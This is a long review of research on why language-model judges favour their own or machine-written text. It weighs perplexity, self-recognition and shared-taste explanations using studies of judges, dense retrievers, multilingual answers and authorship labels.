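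Four of the six judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala and an Open Assistant model) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, were among the weaker models of the time. Wataoka and colleagues then separated the pairs that included one of the judge's own answers from those that did not. At a given difference in perplexity, the same four judges chose their own answer about as often as they would have chosen someone else's. The familiarity explanation predicts this result, and Wataoka and colleagues concluded that the essence of self-preference lies in perplexity.

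The evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests, because the crucial comparison, between how models treat their own text and how they treat other text, covers only four open models from 2023. GPT-4, whose large bias motivated the inquiry, is missing because its perplexities were not available. Wataoka and colleagues tried to fill the gap with Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and found that all of them followed perplexity more than people did. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on these models' answers, so the comparison could not include them.

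One of those four, the Open Assistant model, overrated predictable answers, and its own answers were predictable to it, so under the theory it should have favoured them. Instead, its self-preference score was slightly negative, although this may be an artefact of how often the model lost.

The bins also matched answers on perplexity alone. Longer answers usually have lower perplexity per token, because each word has more context before it, and judges often favour long answers more than people do. This length bias could produce some of the same curves.

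### Adjusting for likelihood in newer judges

The 2026 tests use stronger models and better controls. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge predicted each answer (the answer's likelihood), then added this to a statistical model of the judges' choices that already accounted for the answers' quality, length and style. Before they added likelihood, having a judge from the same model family multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.35 (a log-odds coefficient of 0.299). Afterwards, it multiplied them by 1.12 (a coefficient of 0.116). In an otherwise even contest, the answer's chance of winning would fall from 57% to 53%. The remaining family effect was still statistically significant, and likelihood strongly predicted the judges' choices.

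The coefficient fell by 61%, but Awuni and colleagues warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the same-family premium. They call the fall attenuation, which means only that the coefficient shrank. Mediation would be the causal claim that sharing a family makes the text more predictable and that this predictability then increases judges' support for it.

One of their reasons is that odds ratios can change when a model gains a new predictor, even if the predictor has nothing to do with family. For example, a family tie might triple an answer's odds of winning on two equally common kinds of prompt, where its chances would otherwise be 20% and 80%. Across both kinds together, the tie would raise its average chance from 50% to about 68%, which is an odds ratio of only 2.1. In simple cases like this, adding the missing predictor, prompt type, makes the family coefficient grow, so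 this alone is unlikely to explain the fall that Awuni and colleagues saw. But it does mean that we can't read the percentage as a share of the effect.

The other reason is more serious. A developer might train all its models on similar answers, which could make such answers predictable to the models and, separately, teach the models to rate them highly. Adjusting for likelihood would then shrink the family coefficient even if likelihood did not influence any verdict.

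Awuni and colleagues also measured likelihood on only the first 400 characters of each answer (about 60 to 70 words) and did not check whether a longer extract gave the same result. Chatbots have habitual ways of beginning an answer, so the opening may reveal the model family more clearly than the rest of the text. If so, the likelihood measure would partly reflect which model family wrote the answer.

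To compare texts of similar perplexity, Pombal and colleagues sorted all the texts into four equal groups by how predictable each was to the judge. They did this for nine open judges, then recalculated within each group the ratio of undeserved passes for the judge's own text to those for other text. If familiarity fully explained why judges favour their own text, the ratio should be about 1 in every group. Among the most predictable quarter of texts, it was 1.48 for computer programs (95% interval 1.10 to 2.61), 1.03 for medical conversations (1.01 to 1.06) and 0.94 for simple instructions (0.89 to 1.03).

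Some self-preference remained for programs, very little for medical conversations and none for simple instructions. The other three groups provide almost no evidence, because the judges rarely wrote text that unpredictable. For example, in one of these groups the ratio for programs was 17.6, with an interval from 0 to 44.

Even the ratio of 1.48 does not rule out the familiarity explanation. A quarter of all texts is a broad group, and a judge's own programs may have been the most predictable within it, so familiarity could still have raised the ratio. Pombal and colleagues also left GPT-5 out of the nine judges because they had no access to its probabilities. Whether familiarity explains GPT-5's bias, the largest in their study, therefore remains untested, as it was for GPT-4's bias in Wataoka and colleagues' study.

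### A parallel dispute about search engines

Researchers who study search have been debating the same question, with some sharper experiments. Many search systems use a small language model called a dense retriever. It turns the query and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores a document's relevance by how well its embedding matches the query's. Several popular retrievers rank machine-written paraphrases above the human originals, a tendency called source bias.

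In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that low perplexity causes this bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite human documents at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less probable words, so a lower temperature gives more predictable text. Human annotators checked that the meaning hardly changed. As the average perplexity of the rewritten documents rose, their relevance scores from the retriever ANCE fell, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three collections of documents.

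This is closer to an experiment on perplexity than anything in the research on judges, but temperature changes more than predictability. Text written at a high temperature may also contain odder word choices and looser phrasing, and these could affect a retriever's scores directly.

For a firmer estimate, Wang and colleagues used an instrumental variable, a method that looks for something that changes the suspected cause and has no other way of affecting the outcome. Their instrument was whether a person or a machine wrote the document. Because this has only two values, the estimated effect of perplexity amounts to a simple ratio, where *R* is the average relevance score and *P* the average perplexity:

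$$\hat\beta = \frac{R_{\text{machine}} - R_{\text{human}}}{P_{\text{machine}} - P_{\text{human}}}$$

Machine text has lower perplexity, so the denominator is negative, and the estimate will be negative whenever the retriever favours machine text, whatever the reason. The method assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute.

Even with this assumption, only 10 of the 18 combinations of retriever and collection showed a statistically significant negative effect. In the collection of scientific papers, only one of the six retrievers did.

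Wang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the link, something the research on judges lacks. Let *L*₁ be the error a model makes when predicting a document's words, *L*₂ its error when matching the document to a relevant query, and *d* the document's embedding. They prove that, under certain conditions,

$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial d} = K \odot \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial d}$$

where every entry of *K* is positive and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. To a first approximation, then, any small change to a document that makes each of its words easier to predict also makes the document look more relevant. The proof needs the embeddings of a query and its relevant document to point in the same direction. It also needs fine-tuning, the later training that turns a general language model into a retriever, to leave intact the connection between the embeddings and the words they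 stand for.

In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested four retrievers before and after fine-tuning, because earlier studies had tested only fine-tuned ones. They used two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of general questions, each with human documents and Llama 2 paraphrases of them. They measured bias as the difference between the ranking scores of the human and machine versions, as a percentage of the average of the two.

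Before fine-tuning, the retrievers had no general preference for machine text. One, Contriever, favoured human text by about 20% on the scientific collection and 18% on the general one. Another, E5, strongly favoured machine text on the scientific collection and human text on the general one. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and human-written passages, Contriever favoured machine text by 26% on the scientific collection and 23% on the general one. The top-ranked results now favoured machine text in seven of the eight combinations of retriever and collection.

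Changing the training text could reverse the bias. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on the human version of the general collection, it favoured human text by 96%. When they trained it on Llama's paraphrases of the same passages, it favoured machine text by 50%. The test documents were the same each time, so a fixed property of those documents, such as their perplexity under a standard model, can't explain the reversal.

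Familiarity could explain these two results if training on Llama's paraphrases made Llama's style familiar. It would not explain the MS MARCO result, where training on human text made retrievers favour machine text.

Xion and Nejdl also tested perplexity directly. They attached a word-predicting layer to each retriever to measure how predictable each passage was to that retriever, then checked how often the more predictable version of a passage got the higher relevance score. By chance this would happen half the time. For Contriever on the scientific collection, it happened 42% of the time before training on MS MARCO and 46% afterwards. The reversals are stronger evidence than this test, because fine-tuning may have changed the retriever so much that the added layer no longer fits it and gives poor estimates of perplexity.

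Retrievers are much smaller than the models people use as judges, and they compare embeddings instead of reading instructions and giving a verdict, so neither side's results carry over directly to judges. But the results show that a bias towards machine text can appear, disappear and change direction with training, which is hard to explain if the bias is inherent to language models.

### Answers in different languages

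Judges tend to choose English answers over answers in other languages. English dominates most training data, so this could be an extreme form of the familiarity effect. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this with multiple-choice questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. The judge saw a right answer and a wrong one, often in different languages, and was told to ignore the language.

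The judges tended to prefer answers with lower perplexity, but the correlations were only around −0.3 to −0.4, enough to account for 9% to 16% of the variation. Zhou and colleagues then compared two statistical models of the preferences of M-Prometheus, an open model built for judging in many languages. One used perplexity alone, and the other added the language of the answers. Adding language improved the predictions a lot for Yoruba but only a little for Chinese. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

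The perplexity measurements were rather noisy. To stop unusual phrasing from distorting the figures, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each answer in the judge's style, but they could not check the thousands of rewrites by hand. They acknowledge that this noise could make perplexity look less important than it is and language more important. Perplexity per token is also a doubtful way to compare languages. Models often split words from less common languages into many small pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to guess from the first ones. Perplexity per token may therefore overstate how familiar a Yoruba answer is to the judge.

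### Cause or marker?

Most of these studies find that judges give higher scores to text they can predict well, but it is less clear that predictability causes the higher scores.

Judges may favour predictable text because it is better: clear writing leads the reader to expect what comes next. Comparing judges with people partly answers this objection, since people value clarity too. Awuni and colleagues also found that likelihood mattered even after they allowed for quality. But they measured quality using the judges' own verdicts, and a noisy measure leaves some differences in quality uncorrected. The objection is weaker for the same-family premium than for a general preference for predictable text, because if a Qwen answer is clearer than a Yi answer, a Yi judge should rate it higher too.

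A common cause of low perplexity and high scores is harder to rule out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies two influences on self-preference: the style of a response and the data used in a judge's later training. Either could affect both perplexity and scores. Training on a certain style makes that style more predictable, and if the training also rewards the style, the judge will learn to score it highly. Human annotators' preference for typical text could also contribute to the link between predictability and high scores.

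Awuni and colleagues call for an experiment that varies predictability while holding quality fixed. One way would be to write two paraphrases of the same answer, each more predictable to a different judge. If both judges prefer the same paraphrase, it is probably better written. If each prefers the one it finds more predictable, quality alone can't explain the result, although a preference learned in training still could.

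To separate familiarity from taste, researchers would have to change what a judge finds predictable without teaching it what to prefer. They could take two copies of a judge and train one to predict a large amount of text in an unusual style, without any ratings, comparisons or questions. If that copy then scored new text in the style higher than the other copy did, familiarity would be the likely cause. Xion and Nejdl's retraining of Contriever comes closest, but it also taught the retriever which passages to rank highly, so it changed familiarity and taste together. Until someone runs such an experiment on judges, there is better evidence that low perplexity marks the text a judge will overrate than that it causes the overrating.

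## Do judges recognise their own writing and favour it for that reason?

According to the recognition explanation, a judge scores its own text higher because it can tell that it wrote the text. The familiarity explanation does not require the judge to be able to tell who wrote it.

This explanation claims that models can tell their own text from other text, that they do so while judging without being asked, and that this raises the score they give. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could pass every test of authorship and still ignore authorship when it grades. Self-recognition here means only that a model's answers about authorship are right more often than chance, which doesn't require a sense of self.

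### The original experiments

The idea that judges favour their own writing because they recognise it comes mainly from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include summaries written by people. Each model saw its own summary beside one by a person or another model. Some prompts asked which summary was better, and others asked which one the model had written. For each question, the model's score was the probability it gave to its own summary, averaged over the two orders in which the summaries could be shown.

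GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models tested were less accurate, and one of them, Llama 2, could distinguish its summaries from those written by people but not from those written by other models. All three preferred their own summaries, most strongly when the alternative was written by a person.

Recognition was much weaker when the models judged one summary at a time. GPT-4's average estimate of the probability that it had written a summary was 3.9% for its own, 3.0% for GPT-3.5's and 1.3% for human ones, but 19.5% for Llama 2's. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 labelled most summaries as their own, whoever had written them.

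Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own writing. They used pairs of summaries from 500 articles, with the model's own summary as the right answer. Both models then recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time and preferred them more strongly. Across the different versions of the models, preference scores rose roughly linearly with recognition scores. Training on one collection of articles had similar effects when the models were tested on the other.

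As controls, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to pick the longer summary, count vowels, compare readability, always answer "1" or answer at random. These models fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which they took as a sign that fine-tuning had not created the relation. But some of the controls had to fall on that line. A model that always answers "1" chooses its own summary in exactly one of the two orders in which the summaries are shown, so it scores 0.5 for both recognition and preference.

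The length control is harder to interpret. If learning to pick longer summaries moves recognition and preference together, both may depend on length. Panickssery and colleagues reply that a model may recognise itself by its wordiness, so length would be part of recognition rather than a rival explanation. That is a fair point, but it makes the recognition explanation hard to refute.

The training format is a bigger problem. Whether the model is asked which summary it wrote or which is better, it sees two summaries and answers "1" or "2". After many training examples in which the right answer is its own summary, it may keep choosing its own when asked which is better. Recognition and preference would then rise together in the fine-tuned models, even if recognition played no part in ordinary judging.

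Panickssery and colleagues wrote that their experiments were evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference but did not fully validate that hypothesis, and that they had not controlled for the quality of the news summaries. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the same summaries and found no self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, though that result was doubtful.

### Do newer models recognise their own text?

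Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500. Each then read all the texts, one at a time, and judged whether it had written them. Average accuracy was 82% on the short texts and 72% on the long ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90%, because nine in ten texts came from other models.

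When the models had to pick the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, which is about chance. For the long texts, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. About half the models never named themselves. In the yes-or-no test, telling the models beforehand which ten had taken part barely helped.

The models' written reasoning suggests why they misidentified authors. They often treated GPT and Claude as the top models and credited them with any text that seemed good. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it used the phrase "not merely X but Y". Gemini wrote that text, and Gemini used "not merely" more often than any other model in the test. GPT-5 also rejected "gpt-5" as a possible author because it took the name to be fake. When asked who it was, GLM, a Chinese model, identified itself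 as Claude in half of the trials.

Bai and colleagues conclude that recognition is probably not the main reason for self-preference. But a judge could recognise its own writing well enough to favour it and still fail their tests. If one text in ten is its own, a model that answers "yes" to 60% of its own texts and 40% of the others can tell them apart to some extent, yet its accuracy is only 60%, far below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". To pick itself from a list of authors, a model must also identify itself by name, but a judge could respond to its own style without being able to do that.

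In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety-related questions and code to explain why earlier studies had conflicting results. How accurately the models recognised their own writing depended heavily on the kind of text and how the researchers presented it. The models were generally more accurate when given two texts side by side than when given one.

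Much of the apparent recognition was a judgment of quality. St. Amand and colleagues compared how often each model claimed its own text with how often it rated that text as better. In side-by-side tests, preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition, depending on the task. Accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points a model led its opponent on Arena, the human-voted leaderboard formerly called Chatbot Arena. Against stronger opponents, models often did worse than chance because they claimed the opponent's text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study by Davidson and colleagues, in which models chose whichever answer they rated best.

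This suggests that the causation may be reversed, with a judge identifying a text as its own because it prefers that text. Panickssery and colleagues tested a different form of reverse causation, checking whether fine-tuning had made the models write better summaries, and found that it had not. That result does not rule out a judge identifying whichever existing summary it prefers as its own.

Some of their own results fit this reading. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two stronger models, and all three models found the human summaries easiest to identify as not their own and also liked them least. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 was poor at recognising its summaries, yet on XSUM its confidence that it had written a summary correlated with its preference for that summary at 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.58 after fine-tuning on 500 XSUM articles.

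Many current models probably have some ability to recognise their own text beyond what quality explains. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurately each model would recognise its own text against an opponent with the same Arena rating. In side-by-side tests, 21 of 23 model set-ups scored above 50%, and for 17 of them the whole confidence interval was above 50%. When models judged one text at a time, 19 of 23 were clearly above 50%, although the scores were closer to chance. However, the tests did not control for length or correctness, and either could reveal which model wrote a text.

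### What gives a text away?

Length can be a strong clue to which model wrote a text. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that a small Llama 3 chat model could often tell its own text from that of other models, but its texts were also often longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, the model lost most or all of this ability, though it could still distinguish its own text from human writing.

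Perplexity would also have been a good clue, because the model's own text had much lower perplexity than human text in all four collections. But the model hardly seemed to use it, since the correlations between perplexity and its answers were never above 0.16 and often had the wrong sign. In most cases it would have done better by choosing the text with lower perplexity as its own. Recognition and familiarity therefore seem to be separate explanations, at least for this model. If models recognised their text by its low perplexity, it would be hard to separate the two explanations in an experiment.

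The base version of Llama 3, which had been pretrained but not trained for chat, couldn't recognise its own text. When shown one text at a time, the chat model ranked its own text above a human one in 52% to 66% of comparisons, while the base model stayed between 48% and 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that the chat model learned during chat training what its own output looks like. The base model may also have failed because it wasn't trained to answer questions about itself.

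They also looked for recognition inside the chat model. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers. They took 290 pairs of texts for which the model had correctly identified both its own text and the human one, and calculated the average difference between the numbers for its own texts and those for the human texts. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model was answering made it say it had written almost any text, and subtracting it made it say it had not. Adding it only while the model was reading the text also changed the answer.

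This is good evidence that something inside the model controls whether it claims to have written a text. The experiments did not show that the same thing is active when the model grades a text without being asked who wrote it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) provides some evidence that models process their own text differently even without being asked to identify it. It measured the entropy of models' next-word predictions, which is low when a model concentrates its predictions on a few words and high when it spreads them widely. Models had lower entropy after reading their own text than after reading another model's, even when both models had been told to write as a pirate or as a scientist. But entropy measures how a model continues a text rather than how it grades one, and familiarity could produce the same difference.

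### Does recognition raise the score?

Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models in a separate prompt whether they had written each text. They then recalculated their ratio of undeserved passes, in which 1 means no self-preference, for the texts that each judge claimed and for those it disowned. The 95% intervals are in brackets:

| Task | Own texts the judge claimed | Own texts the judge disowned |
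|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 1.88 (1.75–2.02) | 0.72 (0.67–0.78) |
| Medical conversations | 1.01 (0.99–1.03) | 0.78 (0.67–0.94) |
| Simple instructions | 1.16 (1.06–1.29) | 1.09 (0.99–1.21) |

The difference is large for programs. Judges were lenient with programs they identified as their own and strict with those they identified as someone else's. Pombal and colleagues consider this consistent with the original study.

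The pattern would also appear if judges claim the programs they think are good. A judge that overlooks a bug will tend to pass the program and claim it, while a judge that spots the bug will fail the program and may disown it. As Pombal and colleagues describe the test, they split only the judge's own programs into claimed and disowned. It would be useful to split other models' programs too. If judges were just as lenient with the ones they wrongly claimed, the leniency might come from their opinion of the code or from the mistaken claim of authorship, but not from correctly recognising their own work.

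Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the texts instead. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles and explained each answer. Each model then judged its own answers against those of the others. The analysis concentrated on cases where the judge had answered incorrectly and its competitor correctly. In these cases, whether a judge identified an answer as its own correlated with whether it preferred that answer (correlation 0.63).

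The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's explanation with synonyms. Judges recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. In a check of 500 examples, people rated the original and altered explanations as equal in quality. The same changes had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, so the synonyms had not simply made the explanations worse. Small changes to the style of computer programs had a similar effect.

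This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that recognition affects ordinary judging, but familiarity predicts the same result. Replacing two of a model's own words will usually make the text less predictable to that model, but should matter less to a judge that did not write it. Mahbub and Feng got the idea of replacing words from detection methods that look for a jump in perplexity after small changes. We can't tell which explanation is right without measuring perplexity before and after the replacements.

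A second experiment went against both explanations. Each judge paraphrased its competitor's answer, so both answers were in its own style. This should have made the competitor's answer more familiar and, if judges recognise themselves by style, harder to tell apart from their own. Yet judges recognised their own answers more often than before and showed more self-preference.

Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judges now relying on content. Even when the styles match, a judge can compare each answer with the one it would give, and use the agreement both to guess the author and to choose the winner. This may also partly explain the 0.63 correlation, because a judge that repeats its own mistake may both prefer the wrong answer and label it as its own.

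They also swapped the explanations, so that the competitor's right answer appeared with the judge's explanation and the judge's wrong answer with the competitor's. The three larger models became more likely to choose the right answer, even though it contradicted their original choice, while the two smaller models became less likely to. Wording as well as agreement therefore seems to affect the larger models' choices, although the cause could again be recognition, familiarity or a preference for that style.

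St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned some models to claim their own text and others to claim a different model's text as theirs. The models then ranked answers in AlpacaEval, a leaderboard of chatbot answers. After the version of the training that most resembled judging, GPT-OSS 20B moved its own answers up by an average of 0.76 places, and Qwen 3 30B moved its own up by 0.45. GPT-OSS trained to claim Qwen's text moved Qwen's answers up by 1.14 places, and Qwen trained to claim the text of the larger GPT-OSS 120B moved that model's answers up by 0.33.

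St. Amand and colleagues argue that if training had only sharpened a model's sense of style, its preference would not have shifted to the new target. But the objection to the original fine-tuning still applies: the models may have learned to choose a certain kind of text and kept choosing it when ranking. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the training format was less like judging, which fits this objection. The third model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven versions of the training.

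A better control would be to train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as Qwen's, using the same examples and the same correct answers. If GPT-OSS then favoured Qwen's text just as much, the preference could be explained without GPT-OSS treating the text as its own. If it favoured the text only after being trained to identify it as its own, the case that recognition causes the preference would be much stronger.

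### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Researchers can remove the need for a judge to recognise its own writing by naming an author for each text. In one test, Panickssery and colleagues labelled each of two summaries with its author's name, sometimes swapping the names. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary with their own name on it, even when the other model or a person had written it. The labels had no clear effect on the CNN/DailyMail articles or for Llama 2.

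A model's reputation can also sway judges when they see its name. Saraf and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge blog posts written by all three. Without labels, each gave 45% to 50% of its overall preference to its own posts, compared with 33% for an even split. With true labels, the share Claude gave its own posts rose to 60%. When Claude's posts carried Gemini's name, their share fell to 18%.

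In general, labelling a post as Claude's raised its score and labelling it as Gemini's lowered it, whichever model was judging. Even Gemini marked down posts labelled as its own. An experiment with real names therefore can't easily separate a judge's preference for itself from a belief that some models write better than others.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) changed what models were told about their own identity. In the main test, a word-association task, a model received two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, and had to put one of the names beside each word. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 made the choice that favoured their own name 87% to 98% of the time.

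When the researchers reached GPT-4o through its programming interface, the figure fell to between 51% and 53%, no better than chance. On the website, the model apparently receives a hidden instruction telling it that it is ChatGPT. It gets no such instruction through the programming interface, where it sometimes identified itself as Claude. When Lehr and colleagues added one line saying that it was ChatGPT, it favoured the name GPT more than 90% of the time. Telling it that it was the rival model almost completely reversed this preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched to favouring Claude when told it was Claude, but it had no significant preference between GPT and Gemini when told it was GPT. The effect also appeared with Kingo, a model the researchers had invented.

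Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates, proposals for security software and medical chatbots connected to their assigned identity. The results show that a stated identity can change a model's preferences, but the main tests concern names rather than pieces of writing. A model that has learned to stay in character as "ChatGPT" may speak well of ChatGPT without favouring ChatGPT's prose. Most experiments on judges use programming interfaces, where the judge may have no stable identity to favour.

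### Labels without style or names

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of labels. Its judges scored selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections, for a total of 300. For each selection, a model chose 20 items from a fixed list of 200 sentences describing events, characters, settings and styles. Because every model used the same list, the wording could not reveal which model had made a selection. However, a simple statistical classifier could still identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

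The ten models first scored every selection, without being told which model had chosen it, on a seven-point scale for originality, depth, coherence and whether the story was worth telling. Seven of them gave their own selections higher average scores. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. They also left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The remaining difference was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06. It had been 0.18 with all ten judges. Another version of the statistical model kept all ten but let the effect differ between judges. The average effect was not significant, but it varied a good deal between judges, so opposite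 biases may have cancelled out.

Chae and colleagues also regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because each judge should find its own selections the most familiar. But all the selections used ready-made sentences in shuffled order, so a judge may not have found its own selections any easier to predict than the others.

For the second experiment, they matched each judge's selections with selections by other models that it had scored similarly. The judge then scored them again, one at a time, each labelled either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Both labels were sometimes false. The "your own selection" label raised scores on all four criteria, by 0.29 to 0.57 points, with an average of 0.43. Who had really made the selection barely affected the scores.

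All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as others'. Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

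True authorship had no effect, but this does not show that judges are fair when they see no labels, because the researchers matched the selections using each judge's own unlabelled scores. If a judge had overrated its own work by half a point, the matching would have paired that work with better work by another model, and the judge would still have scored the two equally. Only the first experiment tests for self-preference without labels.

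Chae and colleagues repeated the label test with 90 research proposals written by the ten models, after another model had rewritten them all in a uniform style. On ten-point scales, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no significant effect on expected effectiveness. The overall effect was smaller than it was for stories.

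### When nobody names the author

In most reviewing, the judge gets no label. For the label effect to operate, it would have to work out from the text that it was the author, and then react as though someone had told it so. If the reaction grows in proportion to the judge's confidence, the extra score for its own text would be about

$$\text{extra score} = \lambda \times (p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{other}})$$

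where λ is the effect of an explicit label and the two values of *p* are the probabilities the judge gives to having written its own text and someone else's. Suppose λ is 0.43 points, as in Chae and colleagues' story test. If a judge gave a probability of 60% for its own text and 40% for other text, the extra score would be 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. With GPT-4's probabilities for single news summaries, 3.9% for its own and 1.3% for human ones, it would be only 0.01.

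This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different models and tasks. Chae and colleagues say that nobody has yet examined whether clues in the writing cause the same bias as an explicit label. The entropy results suggest that a judge might also respond to its own style without being able to report recognising it. But a model reviewer usually reads one manuscript at a time, which is when recognition is weakest. Longer texts did not improve recognition in Bai and colleagues' tests.

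Labels could still reach a model reviewer in other ways. A system that asks a model to improve its own draft often tells the model who wrote it. Authors may also state in a manuscript which model helped them write it. A reviewer that has not been told its own name may not connect the named model with itself, and that model's reputation could affect the review more than any favouritism. An editor can remove either influence by deleting the statement before the model reads the paper.

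## Do language models share a taste for machine-written prose?

The shared-taste explanation concerns machine-written text in general, whereas the familiarity and recognition explanations start from the judge's own text. Models train on overlapping data and on one another's outputs, using similar methods, so they may come to write alike and like the same kind of writing. A judge with that taste would favour any model's prose over a person's, and would favour its own only because it is machine-written.

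If this is right, judges should strongly prefer machine text to human text, but prefer their own text only slightly to that of other models. Any differences between judges should come from their training, so a judge should agree most with models trained on the same sources, even those from another company.

### Where a common taste could come from

A shared taste for machine-written prose may come more from later training than from pretraining. Developers pretrain models on much of the same web text, which could make the models agree with each other. But people wrote most of that text, so it gives the models no clear reason to prefer machine prose. The retrievers that Xion and Nejdl tested also had no general preference for machine text until they were fine-tuned.

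Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice called distillation. They might send 30,000 prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce the answers. The student learns the teacher's phrasing and layout along with some of its knowledge. If many developers copy from the same few teachers, their models will have similar styles.

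Synthetic preference data could spread a taste more directly. To produce this data, a model instead of a human annotator picks the better of two answers. A new model trained on these choices learns to write what the first model approves of, without having to copy the first model's own writing.

### Choosing between human and machine descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) looked for a general preference by asking models to choose between items rather than between pieces of writing. They collected 109 products from a shopping site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, each with a human-written description (the seller's text, the published abstract or Wikipedia's plot summary). GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote a second description of every item. The same five models then saw each pair of descriptions in both orders and chose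 which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review or which film to buy.

Both descriptions were of the same item, so neither choice led to a better product or paper. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models read everything except the abstract. They had a word limit because without one their abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For films, they had only the title and year, so their summaries could differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as style.

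Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, made the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without knowing who had written what. These are the rates at which people and models chose the item with the machine-written description:

| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
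| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap between models' and people's preference for machine-written text is very large for products and absent for GPT-3.5's film summaries. For papers, the case closest to peer review, it is 17 points with GPT-4's abstracts and 11 with GPT-3.5's. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the published ones, so the models' preference may be partly justified. Six human raters are too few to estimate how large the gap would be if working scientists did the rating.

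Yu (2025) suggested in a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be reacting to regularities of style, or that some of the human texts were less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts. They count as bias only the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's. They accepted that style could trigger the preference through a halo effect, in which the prose improves a judge's opinion of the thing it describes. That would still be a mistake, because describing a product well doesn't improve the product.

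### Is there anything extra for the judge's own text?

An earlier version of the study, *AI-AI Bias* (2024), had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". "Their own" could mean text by models in general or text by the judge itself. Żatuchin separated the two by rebuilding the results from 21,828 recorded choices. For each type of item, the five authors and five judges form a table with 25 cells, and each cell has several parts:

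$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij}$$

*y* is the share of choices in which judge *j* preferred author *i*'s text to the human text, and μ is the overall average. The term *a* measures how attractive an author's text is to every judge, *b* measures how far a judge leans towards machine text in general, and *e* is noise. The own-model premium, γ, applies only where the judge is also the author. In a complete table, γ equals the average of the five cells where models judge their own text minus the average of the other 20.

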